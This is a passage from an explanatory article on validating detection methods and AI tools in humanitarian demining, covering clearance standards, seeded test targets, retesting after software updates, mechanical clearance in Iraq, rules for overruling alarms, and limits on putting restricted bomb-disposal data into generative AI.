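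The rule therefore applied to cleared land and did not set a PD for detectors. The committee explained that contractors should still aim for 100%, and that the figure was lower only because nobody could give an absolute guarantee. It also noted that no common guidelines existed for measuring or verifying 99.6%.

A better number was hard to find. Trevelyan (2000), in *Quality Standards for Demining*, describes a proposal to accept about three remaining devices per 1,000 square metres, but most minefields in Afghanistan had held fewer than that before clearance. Trevelyan used Afghan records to estimate that an acceptable level was between one device per 10,000 square metres and one per 100,000.

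The International Mine Action Standards (IMAS) replaced the first UN standards in 2001. Their current definition of a cleared area requires the removal or destruction of all specified hazards to a specified depth. Robert Keeley, a former British Army bomb-disposal officer, explains that the definition contains no percentage.

A revision adopted in January 2026 gives automated survey a clearer role. Land can now be released when the evidence meets national criteria, regardless of which activity produced it, according to UNMAS's *One Humanity Summary Report* (2026). Remote sensing can serve the purpose of a technical survey "when properly trialed". The revision also replaces the terms "technical" and "non-technical" with "intrusive" and "non-intrusive".

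National authorities still have to decide what counts as a proper trial. At an international meeting in April 2026, the founder of a Libyan clearance organisation said that questions about drones, including whether a drone survey can stand alone, had been unresolved since his teams first tried them in 2016. There is also pressure to move quickly. HALO's chief executive told the meeting that its workforce had fallen from about 11,500 to 7,500 in less than 18 months, and called for faster use of technology.

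Keeley argues that land should carry the same remaining risk whatever method a team used to release it. He points out that partial clearance can increase the danger, because people who had stayed away from a minefield start to use it. Software that finds most surface mines could have this effect if an authority treated a lack of detections as proof that a field was safe.

### Testing crews while they work

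Inspectors can't confirm that land is clear by rechecking a small part of it afterwards. If a team has left one mine behind, inspectors who search 1% of the site have a one in 100 chance of finding it. They may also use the same kind of detector that missed it the first time.

Trevelyan proposed hiding harmless, numbered targets in the ground shortly before deminers search it. A supervisor could throw small pieces of metal from a safe lane to positions chosen by a computer. The deminers would not know how many there were or where they were, and would hand in each one they found. Another 40 to 50 targets, buried at various depths in ground already cleared, would show how deep the team could detect them.

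According to Trevelyan, a team that found all 200 of 200 targets could be 90% certain that it had covered 99% of the area. The formula above gives 87% certainty, and reaching 90% would take 230 targets. The method still needed field trials when he described it, but it would give deminers prompt feedback on their misses, which searchers rarely get. Supervisors could hide inert devices in the same way on a stretch of road before a crew's practice search.

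### When a test result expires

Gasser says that two identical AI systems with different training data "are not at all the same thing". An update that retrains the software can therefore invalidate an old test result, even if the vehicle, sensor and screen stay the same.

Suppose the old version found 95 targets out of 100 and the new one also finds 95, but misses five that the old one found. If those five are all of one type, a crew that has learned the old version's weaknesses will trust the new one too much on that type. Testers should therefore compare the two versions target by target as well as by total.

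Testers can often retest updated software cheaply by running it on sensor data recorded in the earlier trial. But if the developers have trained the software on those recordings, a good score may show only that it has learned those particular recordings, so the testers should withhold some from the developers. If the update changes the display or the number of alarms, the testers also need to repeat the test with crews.

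Old recordings are of little use in a new region, where the soil, the clutter and the devices may all differ. *Metal detector handbook for humanitarian demining* (Guelle, Smith and colleagues, 2003) reports that accidents have happened because deminers and their supervisors did not understand their detector's limits. Its introduction says that users must know how deep their detector can reach where they are working.

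A small local check can catch a serious failure. A radar that finds only 30% of targets, as in Talbott's poor lanes, has almost no chance of finding ten test items out of ten. But finding all ten shows only that the PD is above 74%, with 95% confidence. That isn't enough to re-establish a claimed PD of 99.6%, so the team should keep a slower method as a backup until it has more evidence from the new area.

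### Mechanical diggers in Iraq

*Mechanical Equipment in IED Clearance*, by Lodhammar and Wilkinson, describes how UNMAS brought earth-moving machinery into service in Iraq that many specialists opposed. The machinery used no AI, but the dispute was also about whether to trust professional experience or a new method. Both writers worked for UNMAS in Iraq, so they were defending their own programme.

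From 2015, UNMAS had to clear improvised devices from areas that Islamic State had occupied, many of them full of rubble. At first it relied on commercial companies staffed largely by former soldiers. These companies argued that using machines was dangerous and broke the principles of bomb disposal, which include working remotely where possible and spending as little time as possible near a device. They expected machines to be useful for little except moving rubble, and said that manual teams were quicker, more flexible and cheaper. Lodhammar and Wilkinson also suspect a financial motive, because large manual teams justified valuable contracts.

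UNMAS used front-end loaders and long-arm excavators with armour to protect the driver. The machines opened roads and spread out rubble so that people could check it. In rural areas they also helped locate devices, some of which the drivers pulled apart and removed. The drivers were not bomb technicians, but they had learned to recognise devices and their components. Acceptance grew partly because contract changes let in humanitarian organisations that had used machines elsewhere.

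One of UNMAS's partner organisations cleared 1,299 devices by machine on UNMAS projects without an accidental explosion, although the companies had predicted many. In all its work in Iraq from July 2018 to September 2021, it cleared 3,501 devices by machine with five partial detonations, or about one in 700, and no casualties.

This is good evidence against the prediction, at least for that partner and the devices it chose to clear by machine. It is weaker evidence that machines are better than manual teams, because Lodhammar and Wilkinson give no accident rate for manual work on similar devices. They report that machines were often much faster where soil or scrap metal interfered with detectors, but give no figures. They also had yet to work out how many hours a week a machine must run to justify its cost. The record does not show how many devices the machines left behind.

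In *Why is Humanitarian Mine Action a world apart from military demining?*, Smith (2016), the equipment designer quoted earlier, describes an armoured bulldozer in Iraq that only pushed mines and munitions into a pile, which was then very dangerous to search. He concludes that such machines can never clear land to a humanitarian standard. His conclusion is compatible with UNMAS's results if people check the ground after the machine. Lodhammar and Wilkinson also want machines to work closely with clearance teams, and they list armour specifications and checks on clearance depth as unfinished work.

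The companies' objections were reasonable while nobody had any figures, and several were predictions that UNMAS could test. UNMAS would have learned more by recording accidents, costs and missed devices in the same way for manual and mechanical teams from the start.

### Who may overrule a flag

Any member of a crew should be able to stop the search, whatever the machine indicates. Stopping when the machine has raised no alarm usually delays the search by a few minutes, while dismissing an alarm can lead to deaths. In its standards for South Sudan, UNMAS (2022) similarly asks anyone who believes that an activity will fail or cause harm to report it.

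Dismissing an alarm needs a stricter rule. A named person, such as the crew's commander, should decide, using criteria the organisation has written in advance. If there is no time to ask that person, the criteria can let a driver dismiss certain alarms, for example where a harmless cause is visible exactly under the mark. A remote analyst should not be able to cancel a crew's decision to stop, but can supply facts to help the commander decide.

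The system should automatically save the time, place, sensor data, software version and alarm threshold. The crew should add what they saw, who made the decision and why, and what was in the ground if anyone dug there. Gasser warns that a machine-learning system leaves no audit trail after a serious error. Even if investigators couldn't explain the error, they could use the saved data and the same software version to reproduce it and check whether a later version repeats it.

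Written criteria also help to establish who is responsible when a device is missed. Under *Global SOPs Chap 3 Releasing Land*, a set of demining procedures on Smith's website, people who strictly follow the agreed rules are not responsible for a decision that turns out to be wrong, but the organisation must change the rules without delay. Suppose a rule allows crews to pass any spot with less than a 2% chance of holding a device. If they pass 1,000 spots with a 1% chance each, they will leave about ten devices behind without breaking the rule, and whoever approved the threshold should be held responsible for them.

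A commander who ignores the rule should answer personally for the result. If a developer changes the software without telling its users, or a headquarters sends the system to ground where nobody has tested it, responsibility should move to that developer or headquarters. These are principles for an organisation to adopt, and a court might decide differently. Gasser says that AI raises new questions of liability. Libya's mine action centre told the April 2026 meeting that it was concerned about staying accountable to communities while bringing AI into national standards.

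If an organisation punishes crews every time they wrongly dismiss a threat but ignores needless stops, they will learn to stop for everything. They may also learn to leave awkward decisions out of the record.

### Restricted data and generative AI

Some tools are off limits to bomb technicians for reasons unrelated to accuracy. DefenseScoop's *Military warns EOD techs against uploading ‘highly sensitive’ bomb disposal data* reports that in February 2026 the US military's EOD Technology Center was warning technicians not to put restricted technical material into generative AI systems, including those the Pentagon has approved. The material comes from a library of manuals that technicians use to identify American and foreign weapons and make them safe. Internal correspondence suggested that some users "may be attempting" to upload it, but a Navy spokesperson said there were no known incidents.

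A leak could help somebody make or use an explosive weapon, or show another country which of its weapons American technicians know how to take apart. The warning does not rule out AI in bomb disposal, and the spokesperson said the EOD community was looking for ways to use generative AI with its technical data.

Technicians may not lawfully enter the manuals into a chatbot, so a trial in which the chatbot could read them would overstate the help it could give technicians in practice. Testers should therefore give it only the material that technicians may lawfully enter, and repeat the trial if the rules change.
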